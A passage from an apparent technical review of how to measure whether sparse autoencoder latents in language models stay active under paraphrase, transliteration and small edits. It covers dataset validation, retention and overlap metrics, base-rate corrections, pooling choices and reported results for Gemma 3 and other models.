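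In each language, the other 200 pairs had only one reader each (100 pairs per validator), and these single readers seem to have missed some faults. Validators corrected 13% of the shared Russian pairs but 7.5% of the rest, and 37% of the shared Serbian pairs but 25.5% of the rest. With two readers for every pair, the acceptance rates would probably have been nearer 87% for Russian and 63% for Serbian. The English validators agreed on all 100 shared pairs, accepting 99 and correcting only one. The other 11 English corrections were to pairs that only one person read. Even so, few English paraphrases needed correction, and the English part of this set is much better documented than Huang and colleagues' pairs.

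### Changing the alphabet instead of the words

Serbian text can be transliterated, or converted from one alphabet to another, with no risk to its meaning. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other, so "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same word. Transliteration changes the characters and the tokens but keeps the words, their order and the emphasis. If a latent turns off, a change in meaning can't be the cause.

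Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, started with 30 short sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced the Serbian versions, and Claude reviewed them. Karne tested the script mapping by converting known examples from Latin to Cyrillic and back. A larger set of 300 sentences uses the same method, with native speakers checking the Serbian text.

Transliteration changes only some aspects of a text's form. It should turn off latents for particular tokens or spellings, but not latents for the passive voice or a formal style. A latent might respond to the Serbian word for "former" in both alphabets and still miss every synonym. Passing a transliteration test is therefore weaker evidence that a latent represents meaning than passing a good paraphrase test.

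The model may also be better at one alphabet than the other. The earlier paper assumed that Serbian speakers use the two about equally, but in the later one Karne cites an estimate of roughly 70 to 30 in favour of Latin. The same sentences also take more tokens in Cyrillic, averaging 45.0 compared with 39.5 in Latin, although this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how many latents the two versions shared. If a latent fails only in Cyrillic, the language model may represent the content less well in that alphabet, and the autoencoder may be reflecting this accurately.

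### How a faulty set distorts the results

Paraphrases that change the meaning make latents look more fragile than they are, while near-copies make them look more robust. If a paraphrase changes only one word in twenty, nearly all the token latents stay active along with the meaning latents. In a set with both faults, the errors could offset each other and produce a reasonable average. Researchers can detect near-copies by counting the words or short sequences that the original and its paraphrase share, and they should report this overlap next to the retention rate.

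Some copying is deliberate, since Karne told Claude to keep names, numbers and technical terms. All five of Huang and colleagues' printed pairs also keep the names. This protects the meaning, but we can't use the English pairs to distinguish a latent for a person from a latent for the person's name. That would require some pairs that replace the name with a description, such as "the former secretary of state" for "Hillary Clinton", and a reviewer to check that the context still identifies the person.

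A model's writing style is harder to remove. The ad blocker paraphrase has "adversaries" for "enemy" and "nuanced" for "complicated", and if GPT-4o often makes such choices, latents for informal prose will turn off throughout the set. Someone could then mistake a change of style for a general weakness of the latents. Karne's naturalness check doesn't rule this out, because fluent text can still be recognisably a model's. Comparing GPT-4o's two paraphrases of the same passage would help. If they share many more active latents with each other than with the original, style is a likely reason. Using several models, or people, to write the paraphrases would also help.

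Length is easier to control. Karne's English originals average 21.4 words and their paraphrases 22.3. But a paraphrase can still change the emphasis. "Google bought YouTube" and "YouTube was sold to Google" report the same event but end with different companies. Reading the latents only at the last token, as Karne does, therefore means comparing the model's state after "YouTube" with its state after "Google".

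Cut-off passages are a particular problem at the last token, because the sentence is unfinished there. After "her brother's favorite color was", the model should be predicting a color. If a paraphrase moved the color to the start of the sentence, the model would be predicting something else at the last token. Huang and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging over all the tokens in a passage, but they keep only the first 64 tokens, so a longer paraphrase could lose content that the original kept.

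Similarity filters can also bias a set. LaBSE's scores may depend partly on shared words, so a faithful paraphrase in very different words could fall below the 0.80 cutoff, and Claude would then replace it with one closer to the original. Almost a third of the English paraphrases failed the filter at first, yet the final ones average 0.937. The filter may therefore have removed the pairs most likely to expose a fragile latent. Researchers could check this by keeping the rejected paraphrases and having native speakers judge those too.

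### Using latents to judge the paraphrases

A filter based on latents has a more serious version of the same problem. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, studied whether methods for detecting a particular text in a model's training data still work if a developer paraphrases the text before training. They needed many paraphrased documents and considered human evaluation too expensive, so they used a Semantic Persistence Score, which compares the latent activations of an original with those of its paraphrase.

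They divide the original into passages $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and the paraphrase into matching passages $b_1, \dots, b_K$, and run them through an autoencoder attached to a separate language model. For each pair of passages, they compute the cosine similarity of the latent activations, $c_k$, and the score is the average of these:

$$\text{score} = \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_K}{K}, \qquad c_k = \frac{\sum_i f_i(a_k)\,f_i(b_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i f_i(a_k)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i f_i(b_k)^2}}.$$

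A paraphrase passes if it scores at least 0.60 and shares few enough words with the original. If no attempt passes, the procedure keeps the one that best balances a high score with low word overlap. Ertan and colleagues call the cutoff a heuristic and found no threshold that suited every model, but their formal definition of semantic equivalence still requires the score to reach a threshold.

Filtering paraphrase pairs by this score would make a test of paraphrase invariance circular. The score is high when latents keep similar activations, so the filter favors pairs on which latents are stable. Suppose a latent stays active on 70 of 100 faithful paraphrases, and the filter keeps 65 pairs, including 60 of those 70. The latent's retention rate rises from 70% to 92%, although neither the latent nor the quality of the paraphrases has changed.

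The score can also reject a perfect paraphrase. In the earlier made-up example about the ex-secretary of state, the original had activations of 3.0 for "ex-", 2.0 for the passive voice and 4.0 for politicians. The paraphrase had 2.5 for politicians and 0 for the other two. Suppose it also activates a latent for "former" at 3.0 and one for the active voice at 2.0. All five latents are working correctly, but the cosine is

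$$\frac{4.0\times 2.5}{\sqrt{3^2+2^2+4^2}\;\sqrt{2.5^2+3^2+2^2}} \approx 0.42,$$

which is well below 0.60. If someone changed the original only by adding "not" before "greeted", those three latents might keep exactly the same values. Unless other latents registered the negation, this sentence would score 1 while denying what the original asserts.

Ertan and colleagues tested a harsher version of their paraphrases, with names, numbers and dates removed. It scored lower than the ordinary version for every dataset and every autoencoder layer they tried, which they present as evidence that the score tracks meaning. But the harsher version also shared fewer words with the original in every combination of dataset and paraphrasing model they report, so the lower scores could reflect the loss of meaning, the change in wording or both.

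This matters less for their own question, because they weren't testing whether latents are stable, and they also checked whether models trained on the paraphrases could still answer questions about the material. They took the autoencoder from a different language model, but that would only partly fix the problem for a test of latents, because both autoencoders could depend on wording in similar ways. A judge that uses no latents, such as a person with a list of forbidden changes, would be safer.

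### Texts that should turn a latent off

Paraphrases alone can't show whether a latent is selective, so both sets include unrelated texts for comparison. Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and alphabet, within three words of its length. Huang and colleagues used paraphrases of other passages. In their baseline autoencoder, rare latents that were active on a passage were also active on a paraphrase of a different passage about 45% of the time.

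Unrelated texts are an easy test because they usually differ from the original in topic as well as wording. A harder test uses texts that share most of the original's words but mean something else. Karne doesn't include this test, arguing that two texts with the same wording can't differ in meaning. That is true of identical wording, but changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. One of Karne's examples for the validators changes a committee's vote to "approve" a budget into a vote to "reject" it.

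PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a 2019 dataset for paraphrase detection, contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. In many pairs, the two sentences mean different things because some of the words have changed places. "The senator criticised the reporter" and "The reporter criticised the senator" would be such a pair. A program that detects paraphrases by counting shared words mistakes these pairs for paraphrases.

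Karne's list of forbidden changes could be used to make controls like these. Flipping a negation, changing a number or swapping the subject and object gives a text with almost the same wording but a different meaning. But the change has to remove whatever the latent is supposed to represent. Swapping the senator and the reporter leaves a politician in the sentence, so a latent for politicians should stay active. The table shows a suitable control for that latent, with "The ex-secretary of state was greeted by voters at a rally" as the original.

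| Second text | Latent for politicians | Latent for "ex-" |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "Voters greeted the former secretary of state at a rally" | on | off |
| Similar wording: "The ex-secretary of the chess club was greeted by members at a rally" | off | on |
| Unrelated: "Bake the bread until the crust is brown" | off | off |

Neither set includes texts like the one in the second row. Karne's comparisons between English and Russian partly make up for this, because the two versions share few tokens, so a latent that is active on both is unlikely to depend on a particular word. But within English, a latent that stays active on a paraphrase may be responding to the meaning or just to words that both texts contain.

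## How is invariance to paraphrase measured?

Most measures of paraphrase invariance start from a yes-or-no record of which latents are active on which texts. They differ in what they count and how they average it, so the same record can give quite different scores. Below, $A_i(x)$ is 1 if latent *i* is active on text *x* and 0 if it isn't.

### Retention and miss rates

Huang and colleagues define the retention rate of a single latent as

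$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\mathbb{P}_{x'\sim \mathrm{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big].$$

A latent's retention rate is the share of a text's paraphrases that activate the latent, averaged over the texts that activate it. If a latent is active on two texts, and also on both paraphrases of the first and one of the two paraphrases of the second, its retention rate is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

A single figure for many latents depends on how they are weighted. Suppose one latent is active on nine texts and stays active on every paraphrase, while another is active on one text and doesn't stay active when it is paraphrased. Pooling the ten cases gives 90%, but averaging the two latents' rates gives 50%. Huang and colleagues report 0.585 for rare latents in one comparison and 0.690 in another, for what seems to be the same baseline. They don't discuss the difference, but weighting might explain it.

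An average of 0.6 could mean that every latent is invariant to 60% of paraphrases, or that 60% of latents are invariant to all paraphrases and the rest to none. An auditor could work around the problem by choosing better latents only in the second case. For most rare latents, we can't tell which is true from Huang and colleagues' data. Their rate is based on about 918 cases, and the autoencoder has about 2,600 rare latents, so at least about 65% of those latents have no cases in the data.

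The miss rate counts failures instead of successes. Karne calculates it over a pool *P* of pairs, each made up of a latent *i* and a sentence *s*. With $s_c$ for the version of the sentence in form *c*, such as an English paraphrase, the miss rate is

$$\mathrm{MR}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,s)\in P}\big(1 - A_i(s_c)\big).$$

If the pool contains every latent active on each original, this measure is 1 minus the pooled retention rate. Karne's pool includes only latents that are active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels describe content. Claude produced the Russian paraphrase by translating the English one, so every latent in the pool has already passed a test very similar to the one on the English paraphrase.

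Counting only latents that are also active on a Russian paraphrase can greatly lower the measured miss rate. Suppose 100 latents are active on an original text and 70 of them are active on its English paraphrase, for a miss rate of 30%. If 50 of the 100 are also active on the Russian paraphrase, and 46 of those 50 are active on the English one, the miss rate among the 50 is 8%. Both figures are correct, but only the 30% figure applies to a latent chosen without the Russian test.

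A miss can also result from a poor label. Karne inspected 60 misses on Serbian sentences and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of them. In the others, the label poorly described what had originally activated the latent. Karne adds that a more general latent may activate instead, in which case the autoencoder still records some of the content.

### Overlap between active sets

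Jaccard overlap compares all the active latents at once. If $F(x)$ is the active set of text *x*, then

$$J(x,x') = \frac{|F(x)\cap F(x')|}{|F(x)\cup F(x')|}.$$

Suppose an original and its paraphrase each have 20 active latents and share 15. Together they activate 20 + 20 − 15 = 25 different latents, so the Jaccard overlap is 15/25 = 0.60. The retention rate is 15/20 = 75%. In general, if both sets have *n* latents and share *c*, then $J = c/(2n-c)$, and solving for the retention rate gives

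$$\frac{c}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

This conversion works for one pair of texts, but it overstates mean retention when applied to an average overlap. For example, two pairs with overlaps of 0.3 and 0.9 have a mean overlap of 0.6, which converts to 75%. Their retention rates are about 46% and 95%, with a mean of about 70%.

The conversion also fails when the sets differ in size. If the original has 20 active latents, the paraphrase has 40, and they share 18, retention is 90% but the Jaccard overlap is 18/42, or about 0.43. Retention doesn't count the 22 latents that are active only in the paraphrase, and these could matter to someone who relies on a latent staying inactive. Retention is 45% when measured from the paraphrase back to the original, whereas Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions.

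### Changes in strength

A latent can stay active and still become much weaker. The simplest measure of this change is the ratio $f_i(x')/f_i(x)$, which is 2.5/4.0 = 0.63 for the politicians latent in the made-up example about the ex-secretary of state. A ratio is usually better than a difference because latents have different scales. At one layer of Gemma-3-27B, Karne found activation thresholds from about 200 to 5,200, so a fall of 100 is about half the lowest threshold but only 2% of the highest.

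Huang and colleagues add up the contributions of the rare latents that were active on the original, and divide their total on the paraphrase by their total on the original. The baseline ratio is 0.735. The ratio can hide large changes in individual latents. If two latents go from 4.0 and 1.0 to 0 and 5.0, the ratio is 1, even though the first latent no longer contributes.

Selection also partly explains ratios below 1. The calculation includes only latents active on the original, which favors latents that happened to be high there and leaves out any that the paraphrase switched on. The ratio would therefore tend to fall below 1 even if we chose at random which text to call the original. An easy check is to repeat the calculation with the two texts swapped. If that ratio is also about 0.7, paraphrasing hasn't weakened the latents overall.

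*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* leaves strength out almost entirely, and its future work section suggests including it.

### Correcting for latents that are often active

A latent that is always active has a retention rate of 1.0, so the retention rate needs to be compared with the latent's base rate, *p*, the probability that it is active on an unrelated text.

This kind of comparison comes from research on images. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) gave each unit of a vision network its own threshold, so that it fired on 1% of random inputs (the global firing rate, *G*). They then slightly altered inputs that activated the unit almost as strongly as possible, and measured how often it still fired (the local firing rate, *L*). In one test, the altered versions were the same patch of a video up to five frames earlier or later.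 The score was *L/G*, which can't exceed 100 when *G* is 0.01. Their best single-layer network averaged 32.4, so its units fired on about a third of the altered inputs.

The ratio is fair there because every unit has the same global rate. Sparse autoencoder latents have very different base rates, so dividing by the base rate favors rare latents. A latent with a retention rate of 5% and a base rate of 0.01% would score 500, while one with a retention rate of 60% and a base rate of 1% would score 60.

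A safer correction has the same form as the agreement statistics used to check paraphrases:

$$S^{*} = \frac{S-p}{1-p}.$$

To see why, suppose that a latent follows the meaning on a fraction *q* of paraphrases and fires at its base rate *p* on the rest. Its retention rate is then $S = q + (1-q)p$, and solving for *q* gives the formula. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Retention *S* | Base rate *p* | Ratio *S/p* | Corrected score |
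|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | undefined |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.60 |

After correction, the latent with 60% retention scores higher than the one with 95%. But when the base rate *p* is high, a small change in retention changes the corrected score a lot. With *p* at 0.90, raising retention from 0.95 to 0.96 raises the corrected score from 0.50 to 0.60, so measuring a dense latent reliably takes far more test texts than measuring a sparse one.

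For Huang and colleagues' rare latents, which had a retention rate of 0.690 and were active on mismatched paraphrases 45.2% of the time, the corrected score is 0.43. (This applies the formula to averages, so it is only a rough summary of the individual latents.)

### Stable within a meaning, different between meanings

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, include selectivity in their definition of invariance. They require that two paraphrases have nearly the same representation and that a text with a different meaning has a clearly different one. Without the second condition, a model that represented every text identically would count as perfectly invariant.

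They apply this to the language model's own activation vectors, not to latents. For each of 1,400 starting sentences, they have 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences that mean something else. "What is the official language of France?" comes with the paraphrase "Which language holds official status in France?", a nearby change ("What is the national currency of France?") and a distant one ("What is the longest river in South America?"). They record how far each variant moves the activation vector, and score a direction *v* by

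$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^{\top} S_{\text{sc}}\, v}{v^{\top} S_{\text{sp}}\, v}.$$

The numerator is the average squared movement along *v* when the meaning changes, and the denominator is the same average for paraphrases. A high score means the direction responds to meaning much more than to wording.

The same idea applies to a latent if we use squared changes in its activation. The sentence about the ex-secretary of a chess club, used earlier as a control, keeps most of the original wording but doesn't mention a politician. Suppose the politicians latent is at 4.0 on the original, 2.5 on the paraphrase and 0 on the control. Its squared change is 16 between the original and the control, where the meaning changes, and 2.25 between the original and the paraphrase, where the wording changes. The ratio is about 7. If the "ex-" latent is at 3.0, 0 and 3.0 on the same texts, its ratio is 0. A latent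 with the same activation on all three texts has a ratio of 0/0, which is undefined, so it doesn't score well just for being stable.

As with the earlier controls, the changed text must not contain what the latent represents, so the question about France's currency can't be used to test a latent for France.

Dasgupta and colleagues also search for the directions with the highest ratios, which can select directions that look stable only in the sample. Ten paraphrases can move a vector in at most ten independent directions, and most of their models have 4,096 dimensions, so nearly every direction shows no paraphrase movement in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the denominator and test the chosen directions on ten other paraphrases. Someone who picks the most stable latents out of thousands faces a milder version of this problem and should also retest them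 on new texts.

### Which position in the text?

An autoencoder gives a separate set of activations for each token, so a researcher must decide how to turn them into one result per text.

| Method | When a latent counts as active | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | it is active at the final token | punctuation affects the result, and earlier content may be missing |
| Mean | it is active on the average of the tokens' vectors | the autoencoder was trained on single tokens |
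| Maximum | it is active at any token | longer texts activate more latents |
| Matched words | it is active at the corresponding word in both texts | someone has to align the texts |

Most sentences end in a full stop, so latents for the full stop or the end of a sentence can raise the overlap between two texts. Suppose two paraphrases each activate 20 latents at the last token. They share eight latents for the full stop and six of the other 12. Their Jaccard overlap is 14/26 = 0.54, but 6/18 = 0.33 without the full-stop latents. Punctuation can also lower the overlap. One of Dasgupta and colleagues' paraphrases turns the question about France into an instruction beginning "Identify the language", so its last token is no longer a question mark.

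Averaging avoids this dependence on one token, but the autoencoder did not learn to reconstruct averages of 64 token vectors. Averaging can also make a latent that responds to a single word inactive. Before the activation function, a latent's score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its score on the average vector is the average of its scores on the individual tokens. If it scores 10 on one token and −1 on nine others, its score on the average vector is 0.1, which is below a threshold of 1. Encoding each token first and then averaging the activations would give 1.0.

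Huang and colleagues average the vectors first, and their results suggest that this changes which latents are active. They define rare latents as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, apparently the vectors of single tokens. If latents were active equally often on averaged vectors, a rare latent would be active on a mismatched paraphrase at most about 5% of the time, but the measured rate was 45%. Averaging probably makes texts more alike, because it cancels out many differences between individual tokens. The base rate must therefore be measured with the same procedure as the retention rate. With a base rate of 5%, their corrected score would have been 0.67 instead of 0.43.

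With the maximum, a latent's base rate rises with text length. A latent that is active on 1% of tokens, independently, is active at least once in 23% of 26-token texts and 47% of 64-token texts. Karne tried all three methods and found that overlap was close to 1.0 for everything under the maximum and varied erratically between layers under the mean. Only the last token clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones.

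Dasgupta and colleagues transplanted the meaning-related part of one text's vector into another's and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. They, too, chose the last token because paraphrases had less effect there, but changes in meaning also had less effect there. By their own within-between criterion, the mean was often the better choice, because it gave a higher ratio of the meaning effect to the paraphrase effect in three of their four models. For Llama-3-8B, the ratio was about 55 with the mean and 24 with the last token.

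Matching words is the most direct method for a latent with a narrow trigger. The texts generated for *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* have marks on the tokens that should activate the latent. However, matched words in a paraphrase may follow different text, and the model processes text only from left to right. At "secretary" in "Voters greeted the former secretary", the model has already processed the mention of voters, which comes later in the original.

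### Thresholds and starting texts

Counting any activation above zero as active is reasonable for a JumpReLU autoencoder, which already sets activations below each latent's threshold to zero. In an earlier study, Karne used a cutoff of 0.1 for every model and layer. If the thresholds in that study were similar to the later study's, the lowest of which was about 200, this cutoff had no effect. A cutoff matters for a ReLU autoencoder, which lets very small values through.

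Raising the activation cutoff can raise or lower retention. It excludes weak activations on the original, which are the most likely to be lost, but it also requires stronger activations on the paraphrase. Requiring a strong activation on the original but accepting any activation on the paraphrase could raise retention, so a report needs to give both cutoffs.

The choice of starting texts has a similar effect. Goodfellow and colleagues started from inputs that activated a unit almost maximally, whereas Huang and colleagues count any text on which a latent is active. A latent's activation usually has to drop further from its strongest examples before the latent counts as inactive, so it should stay active on more paraphrases of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* uses ten top examples and five others chosen with more weight on stronger activations.

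Many latents stopped firing when the original examples were cut to about 20 tokens, before any paraphrasing, so the evaluation kept only latents that were active on at least 90% of their own shortened examples. This check kept lost context from looking like sensitivity to wording, but it also means the results apply mostly to latents that don't need much context. The evaluation also required at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens of text, which removed rare latents. Together, the two rules excluded 35% of latents on average in the smaller autoencoders and 79% in those with a million latents.

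### Floors and ceilings

A Jaccard overlap of 0.6 means little without a baseline from unrelated texts. Two sets of 20 latents drawn at random from 16,384 would share about 0.02 latents on average, so their overlap would be almost zero. Karne's later study found an average overlap of 0.13 between unrelated English and Russian sentences. At that overlap, two sets of 20 latents would share four or five, presumably ones that are active on many kinds of text.

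The floor, which is the overlap between unrelated texts, is higher when those texts have more in common. In Karne's earlier study, it was 0.19 when one sentence was in Serbian and the other in English, and 0.28 when both were in Serbian but in different alphabets. For the Serbian pairs, it also fell from about 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.21 in the largest. The floor for English paraphrases should therefore be the overlap between unrelated English sentences of similar length and style, measured in the same model and layer.

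For wording, the later study instead compared the overlap with a ceiling of 1.0, which is the overlap between a text and itself. This shows how much the set of active latents changed, but not how much of the remaining overlap is due to meaning. The ceiling is also not a sensible target, because in the ex-secretary example the overlap was 0.2 even though all the latents worked correctly.

Subtracting the floor from the overlap and dividing the result by 1 minus the floor combines both reference points. An overlap of 0.60 becomes 0.54 with a floor of 0.13 and 0.44 with a floor of 0.28.

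### What the error bars cover

A few hundred texts can produce thousands of latent–text pairs, but these aren't independent observations. If one paraphrase is poor, many latents fail on it together. With *m* pairs per text and a correlation of ρ between pairs from the same text, *N* pairs contain only as much information about the average as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten texts with 20 latents each give 200 pairs, but at a correlation of 0.3 they are worth about 30.

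The right unit to sample depends on what the result should generalise to. Resampling texts shows how much the result might change with other texts, and resampling latents does the same for other latents from the same autoencoder. Training several autoencoders with different seeds shows how much the result depends on the training run.

Karne computed intervals for the miss rates by resampling latents 10,000 times, keeping each latent's sentences together. These intervals were wider than those from resampling individual pairs. Latents supplied few pairs on average. At layer 16, for example, 596 latents with content labels supplied 1,072 pairs, or fewer than two each. This is enough data to estimate an average miss rate but not to judge any one latent.

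Huang and colleagues calculate standard errors across training seeds. Their five baseline autoencoders had a mean retention rate for rare latents of 0.585 on one set of paraphrases, with a standard error of 0.017, and 0.467 on the larger set. The difference is about seven times that standard error, far too large to be noise between seeds. Error bars calculated this way show how much the rate would vary between training runs tested on the same texts, but here the choice of texts made a much larger difference.

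### The minimum to report

Anyone reporting paraphrase invariance should give at least the following:

- the model, layer, and the autoencoder's width and L0 or active budget
- the number of originals and paraphrases, who checked them, and how many words they share
- how the latents were chosen, how many were tested, and how many texts each was tested on
- the position or pooling method, whether pooling came before or after encoding, and the cutoff on each side
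- the retention rate and the base rate on unrelated texts, both from the same procedure, with the spread across latents as well as the mean
- the change in strength among latents that stayed active
- the unit behind the error bars

Most of this fits in a few lines, as in this made-up example for one layer: "We tested 400 latents with content labels, each active at the last token of at least 20 of our 2,000 originals. Mean retention was 82% on paraphrases and 6% on unrelated sentences of similar length, which gives a corrected score of 0.81. Resampling texts gave a 95% interval of 79% to 85% for mean retention on paraphrases. One latent in ten had retention below 50%. Among latents that stayed active, the median strength was 90% of the original."

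## How much do active latents change when a text is reworded?

Rewording a sentence typically turns off between a quarter and a third of the latents that were active at its last token, and other latents turn on in their place. Among latents that have already passed a test for meaning, rewording turns off about 7% to 15%. Adding text before an unchanged sentence can turn off more latents than rewording it does. Most of these figures come from Google's autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models.

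### Overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase

In the earlier of two studies, Karne ran 30 short sentences, their paraphrases and 30 unrelated sentences through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The texts were in English and Serbian, with the Serbian written in both of its alphabets. The autoencoders had 65,536 latents, and Karne recorded which ones were active at the last token in three or four layers of each model.

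The Jaccard overlap of active latents averaged about 0.54 between a sentence and its paraphrase and about 0.28 between unrelated sentences. Paraphrases had the higher overlap in every model and layer. The set of active latents therefore reflects something that paraphrases share, which may include words as well as meaning.

When the same Serbian sentence was written in both alphabets, the active latents had an overlap of 0.58, slightly more than for a sentence and its paraphrase. Karne concludes that latents depend more on meaning than on spelling. However, only the larger models had more overlap between alphabets than between paraphrases.

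| Model | English paraphrase | Unrelated English | Serbian paraphrase, same alphabet | Same Serbian sentence, other alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 4B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 12B | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 27B | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In the smallest model, switching the alphabet changed the set of active latents more than paraphrasing did. The two had about the same effect in the 1B model, and switching the alphabet had a smaller effect than paraphrasing only in models of 4B and larger.

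Paraphrase overlap also fell as the models grew, but the overlap between unrelated English sentences fell by almost the same amount, so the gap between the two stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 at every size. Karne suggests that larger models have finer-grained latents, which distinguish between wordings that a small model treats alike. But much of the decline may just mean that any two texts share fewer latents in a larger model.

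### Changing the alphabet, the wording or the language

Karne's later study used 300 longer sentences, with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. It covered all 62 layers of the 27B model and used smaller autoencoders (16,384 latents), in which only 10 to 20 latents are active on a typical token. Each comparison changed some properties of a text and kept the others.

| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap | Share of latents kept, at most |
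|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | alphabet | 0.73 | 84% |
| English original and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 | 77% |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 | 67% |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | alphabet, wording and language | 0.39 | 56% |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

The last column uses the earlier conversion from overlap to retention, which gives only an upper limit when applied to averages. At layer 31, a text had about 22 active latents, so an English paraphrase would keep about 17 and replace the other five.

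The Russian paraphrases are the best evidence that some latents respond to content, because they share almost no tokens with the English originals. The unrelated Russian sentences had similar lengths and presumably similar punctuation, so neither can explain the difference in overlap between 0.39 and 0.13. But a shared topic could, even if the latents represented nothing about what the sentence claims. A Russian translation that reversed the claim might overlap with the original almost as much.

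Overlap between the English originals and the Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. Overlap between English paraphrases stayed roughly level throughout the network, while overlap between the two Serbian alphabets dropped sharply near the output.

For English paraphrases in the same 27B model, the two studies report overlaps of 0.48 and 0.63. The later study used narrower autoencoders with fewer active latents, more layers, and paraphrases that had to keep names and technical terms. At least the width matters, because Karne found that widening the autoencoders from 16,384 to about 262,000 latents lowered the overlap in every comparison. The choice of model matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different family of autoencoders, the overlap between paraphrases ranged from 0.4 to 0.6 across layers, and the overlap between alphabets averaged only 0.48.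 Each overlap figure therefore applies to one combination of model, autoencoder and texts. Still, paraphrases always overlapped more than unrelated sentences where Karne compared the two.

### Small edits and added context

The active latents at a word can change even if the word and the rest of its sentence stay the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) edited 1,000 prompts in six ways and ran them through 27 autoencoders for eight models. They compared the latents at the same word before and after each edit, so the changes can't be due to a different final token. The table shows five of the edits, applied to "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

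| Edit | Example | Overlap | Latents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.78 | 13% |
| Punctuation added | a comma after "tickets" | 0.69 | 19% |
| Instruction added in front | "Restate and answer this same request:" | 0.39 | 45% |
| Label added in front | "Prompt:" | 0.38 | 48% |
| Unrelated sentence added in front | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 0.38 | 47% |

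These edits show that the number of lost latents is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, although none of the edits is a paraphrase. Replacing Maya with Olivia changes who bought the tickets, but edits of this kind turned off fewer latents than extra punctuation did. Putting a label such as "Prompt:" in front turned off almost half the latents, even though it adds no information about Maya.

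Some of these losses may be correct, since a latent for the first sentence of a text should turn off when another sentence comes before it. Other latents seem to change because attention copies information from the added text. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the unrelated sentence in Pythia-70M, a very small model, the changes they were tracking shrank to about 5% of their original size. A paraphrase that moves a clause to the front of a sentence could similarly change the latents on all the words that follow, even words it leaves unchanged.

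Bolik and colleagues found large losses from adding a single word. They started with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and inserted up to five adjectives before the noun, as in "This is a yellow shovel". They did this for 200 nouns and compared the latents active on the noun itself. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they reasoned that the noun's latents should stay active and that latents for the adjective should join them. (A TopK autoencoder can't do this, because its active budget is fixed.)

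The noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its latents, depending on the layer and the number of adjectives. With one adjective, the loss was smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deep ones. Going from one adjective to five added roughly 20 percentage points to the loss. The first adjective usually removed the largest share of latents, and each later one removed a smaller share of those active just before it was added. The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 models of all five sizes, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

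They then looked for the lost latents in earlier layers by applying the same autoencoder to the model's activations there. Of the latents lost in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% had been active at some earlier point, most of them on the noun itself. When they disappeared, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun, below the threshold but not strongly negative, but in Mistral 7B nearly all had negative scores. A latent's absence at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model never represented the property. One weakness of this check is that the autoencoder wasn't trained on activations from those earlier layers.

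Some of the lost latents may have represented that the noun came right after "a", or that it was the fourth word, and these should turn off when an adjective is inserted before the noun. A loss of 50% therefore does not mean that half the latents for shovels turned off. Bolik and colleagues did not sort the lost latents by what they represent, although they found that automatic labels fit these latents slightly less well than they fit the ones that survived. Adding an adjective also adds meaning, and they caution that their results may not carry over to paraphrases.

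### Latents with content labels

The figures so far count every active latent, including those that ought to change. Karne's test of labels comes closer to measuring whether meaning latents stay active. It uses the four layers of Gemma-3-27B for which Neuronpedia has labels, and the same latents described earlier, which have content labels and were active on both an English sentence and the Russian version of its paraphrase. The table shows how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence, with 95% intervals for the English paraphrases.

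| Layer | Latent–sentence pairs | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, average of both alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,072 | 14.8% (12.4–18.6) | 16.6% | 21.0% |
| 31 | 2,236 | 9.2% (7.0–11.7) | 13.7% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 2,143 | 9.1% (7.7–10.5) | 15.6% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 1,392 | 7.3% (5.8–9.0) | 15.4% | 30.1% |

These latents were active on 22% of unrelated English sentences at layer 16 and 5.5% at layer 53. Correcting retention on English paraphrases for these base rates gives scores of about 0.81 at layer 16 and 0.92 at layer 53.

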